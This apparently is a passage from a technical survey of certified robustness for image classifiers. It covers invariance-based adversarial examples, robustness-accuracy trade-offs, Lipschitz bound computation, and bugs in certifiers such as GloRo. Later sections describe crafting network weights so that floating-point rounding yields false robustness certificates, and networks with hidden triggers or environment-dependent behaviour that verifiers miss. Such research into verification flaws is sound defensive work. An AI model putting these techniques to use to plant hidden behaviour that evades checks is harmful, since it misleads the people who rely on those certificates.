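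When pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and could change by up to 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. For changes of up to 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Another version of the program limited how many pixels could change. It succeeded on 55% of digits, and the successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran these images through a network with a proved accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples for that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it disagreed with people 88% of the time. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees the original picture's label, not the label people give the changed picture. A researcher designed the handmade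 pictures to change the label, so the 88% isn't an estimate of how often such errors would happen in use.

A limit of 0.4 is very permissive, since it allows black pixels to rise to 0.4 and white ones to fall to 0.6. At 0.5, every picture could become the same uniform grey, so all pictures with a certificate would have to share one class. No network could then have higher certified accuracy than a model that always returns the most common digit.

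Excessive stability also appears at smaller limits. An ordinary network agreed with the new labels on 33% of the pictures that were altered by up to 0.3 and that people had relabelled. A network adversarially trained for changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. Agreement fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for larger changes, and even training for changes below 0.1 made a network agree less often than ordinary training did.

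Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set contains no such pictures. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a constructed task, in which one feature is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ and its sign is the correct label. A second feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and, in general, matches the label only 50.5% of the time. Suppose that cleaning the data removes unusual cases, so the second feature matches 99% of the time in both the training and the test set. A model that uses only the second feature then has a certified accuracy of about 99% for changes of up to 0.99, but it is hardly better than guessing outside the cleaned data. MNIST has such features. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 there, though presumably not in handwriting generally.

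Rotating and shifting the training images helped somewhat, but networks trained for large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high resistance to both kinds of error when a network trains on both at once instead of one after the other. It also found that the earlier program for generating examples often mislabeled them, and it used people's labels instead. The mislabeling doesn't undermine the 2020 comparison, which also relied on people's labels.

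According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), perturbations that fool an ordinary model mostly exploit features that don't affect the true label, while those that fool a robust model tend to change features that do. Some "successful" attacks on a very robust model may therefore be cases where the model's changed answer is correct.

The certified radii for photographs are still much smaller. A common l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. They expect the problem to appear on photographs once models become stable against changes that large. A better distance measure would help, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any other picture,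 so copying the label of the nearest known example would always give the right answer.

### Must stability cost accuracy?

Stable classifiers usually have lower ordinary accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where it is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. There are also many weak features, each equal to $\eta y$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, their average has the same sign as $y$ 99.9% of the time.

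An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The theorem states that a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With an ordinary error of 1%, accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. An attacked example looks like one of the rare natural examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can label those correctly only by relying on the weak features, which the attacker controls.

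The result depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If $p$ were 1, a classifier that used only this feature would be both perfectly accurate and stable. The two classes also overlap, so an attacked example may be indistinguishable from a natural example of the other class, even though its label stays the same.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that standard image sets don't look like this. The closest two training images from different classes are 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. Tests usually allow changes of only 0.1 and 0.031. If classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that returns the class of the nearest possible example is perfectly accurate and stable for any change smaller than $r$, because the changed picture is still within $r$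 of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the trade-off on training methods. They found that adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, helped stable networks perform better on new pictures.

The theorem requires separation across the whole distribution, which gaps between sampled images can't establish, as with the same condition in the shift bounds. These gaps also seem to overstate the distance at which the correct label can change. For the digit images, half the gap of 0.737 is 0.37, but people saw different digits after changes of at most 0.3. On CIFAR-10, half the gap of 0.212 is 27/255, slightly more than the 25/255 that can mislead people. Yang and colleagues' argument remains plausible at the usual 8/255.

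Even if a stable and accurate classifier exists, it may be too large to build. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that, for some well-separated problems, the size of a ReLU network that is both stable and correct on new data must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Fitting only the training data stably takes far fewer parameters. If the inputs vary in only a few independent ways, the required size grows exponentially with that smaller number instead.

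Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect stability to the number of parameters. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and its training error is lower than the noise in the labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

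Fitting the labels this closely takes only about $n$ parameters, but keeping the constant near 1 takes about $nd$. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, $nd$ is about 47 million.

When the input dimension $d$ is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at most inputs, so the probability that it matches the noise in $n$ labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to match the noise.

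This requires labels with real noise, and inputs that spread out in all $d$ dimensions, as Gaussian data do. The parameters must also have bounded size and affect the output continuously, since otherwise a single number with enough digits could encode the whole training set. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about how the inputs spread and still prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ on the Lipschitz constant. They also show that when the number of examples is exponential in $d$, no number of parameters can keep the constant small.

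These are lower bounds, so having enough parameters doesn't make a network stable. The theorem also doesn't explain LipNeXt's modest accuracy on ImageNet. If we scale the pictures so that they typically lie at a distance of 1 from their average, the formula gives a minimum constant of about 10 for 1.3 million photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and two billion parameters. On that scale, LipNeXt's constant of 1 per unit of pixel distance becomes about 100, well above the minimum. Real photographs also vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways, which lowers the minimum further.

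### Why a computed Lipschitz bound can be too small

Every Lipschitz certificate relies on a program that computes the bound. If the program returns a number smaller than the true constant, the certified radius may be too large. Power iteration, the standard method for finding a matrix's largest singular value, has this problem by design. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. It then measures how much the matrix stretches that vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below.

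Suppose a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.9, and the starting vector has equal parts in both directions. The first estimate of the largest singular value is 0.951, and five rounds later it is 0.990. If the starting vector has no part in the direction of the larger singular value, the estimate stays at 0.9. If ten layers each have an estimate 1% too low, the product is about 10% too low and every radius is 11% too large.

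Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Each step replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares every singular value and makes the largest one dominate the sum. Taking the corresponding root at the end undoes the squaring. For the same matrix, the estimates are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

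### Flaws in a working certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies three ways the published code for GloRo, the training method with an "abstain" class, could issue false certificates. All three are separate from the problem with power iteration.

The first flaw is in how the code rescales the vector during power iteration. It adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and for layers with very small weights this makes the estimate shrink with each iteration. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled two of its layers without meaningfully changing its behaviour. The certifier then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true figure is at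 most about 13%. The share of test images refuted is 86.8%, not greater than 98.42% as Brau and colleagues state.

The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. To find the strongest competitor, it removed the winning class and every class tied with it. If all scores were equal, no competitor remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the correct radius is zero. The third flaw was a rounding error. With extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz bound could round to 0, which also made every certified radius infinite. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers as bugs. They consider the code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

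They wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code itself. The tool confirmed that whenever the program certifies an output, the prediction cannot change within the stated radius. The program uses exact fractions and Gram iteration. It cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

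On the same networks, the verified certifier came within 0.01 percentage points of the original code's certified accuracy for MNIST and within 0.22 points for CIFAR-10. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, but each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier's main limitation is that it supports only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants (biases). At a radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-10, it certified 35.95% of images as correct and stable, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified method that Tobler and colleagues cite.

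### Rounding inside the network

Tobler and colleagues' proof still assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which keep about seven significant digits. Near one million, these numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0 instead of 0.01.

Rounding also means that the running network has no finite Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. For example, a display that rounds to whole degrees jumps from 7 to 8 as the temperature rises from 7.499 to 7.501, a rate of 500 per degree. Smaller steps across 7.5 give higher rates without limit, so a larger Lipschitz bound can't fix this.

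Murray searched for false certificates from the verified certifier. For ordinary float32 networks, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter, and he found none around test images at the standard radii. He then altered the weights so that large intermediate values would cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Test accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, but he refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The true percentages could be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is a practical concern even at ordinary radii when a network comes from an untrusted source.

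The repair is to require a larger margin. For every competing class $j$, the predicted class's lead $m_j$ must satisfy

$$m_j > L_j\,\varepsilon + E_j,$$

where $L_j$ bounds how fast the lead can change in exact arithmetic, $\varepsilon$ is the radius, and $E_j$ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead, both at the input and anywhere within the radius. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. The bound $E_j$ is tighter if the developer also runs the network at higher precision before deployment and measures the actual rounding errors.

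| Data set | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The method rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. The loss from using it is small except on CIFAR-10, which combines long input vectors with a small radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, while the margin needed in exact arithmetic depends on the radius. The size of the CIFAR-10 network does not explain the loss, because an identical design for handwritten characters lost only about one point.

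Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. He developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions, axioms and main statements himself. This division of labour makes sense because a proof assistant can check each step of a proof but not whether the theorem describes the intended program.

### Rounding in verifiers and in randomized smoothing

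Verifiers for single inputs have the same problem. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic in the network and their own calculations. Its proofs therefore apply to an idealised version of each network. He also describes how Jia and Rinard found false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from a class boundary. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden triggers that a complete verifier missed.

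Some verifiers account for rounding, but this makes many of their bounds too loose to use. The float32 mode of one such verifier, GPUPoly, certified 90% of MNIST images as correct and stable, but at most 0.02% of the images in each of Murray's other four data sets. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither GPUPoly nor Murray's method lost any certificates by accounting for rounding.

Rounding can break the assumption behind randomized smoothing certificates. The theory requires noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap so much that no classifier can reliably tell them apart. But when noise is added to an input and the sum is rounded, its last digits can contain traces of the original input that a classifier could use. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2023), Voráček and Hein give an example where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies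 at a distance of 0.8. Their repaired method works for inputs with a limited set of possible values, such as ordinary image files, and is almost as fast. For the classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the flaw seems to matter mostly for classifiers designed to exploit it.

### Reduced precision and the deployed network

Developers often use 16-bit numbers (float16) to save memory and time. Murray found false certificates for float16 networks at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than for float32. His repaired method certifies nothing in float16 because the possible rounding error is larger than the quantities being added. A sum of 3,072 products can have a relative error of up to about 3,072 times the rounding error of one operation, or 1.5 in float16. Many chips reduce this error by adding 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic,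 a case Murray leaves to future work.

Low-precision training can also make a certificate wrong if the certificate assumes that a constraint holds exactly. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in low precision, and its matrices are only approximately orthogonal between corrections. If 50 layers each had a largest singular value of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of those values would be about 1.05, and a certificate that assumed 1 would overstate every radius by about 5%. A developer can avoid this by using Gram iteration to compute upper bounds on the trained matrices' largest singular values and basing the certificate on those bounds.

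Converting a trained network to fewer bits per weight creates a different network, so the original certificates don't carry over automatically. Differential verification can bound how far apart the outputs of the two versions are. If no score differs by more than 0.05 anywhere in the certified region, a certificate carries over as long as the original margin exceeds what the radius requires by more than 0.1. Murray notes that such methods usually assume exact arithmetic in both versions, so they cover the rounded weights but not the rounding during execution.

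Two machines with identical weights can return different results because they may add the same numbers in different orders. In float32, starting with 100 million, subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding 1 to minus 100 million first and then adding 100 million gives 0. In *No soundness in the real world* (2025), Szász and colleagues gave networks hidden behaviour that depends on details of the execution environment, such as summation order and precision. Some software also replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray's TensorFlow installation did this in float32, so he ran his tests through separate code that followed the standard rounding rules. His theory can allow for this replacement with different constants, but it doesn't yet cover combined operations or chip-specific calculations.
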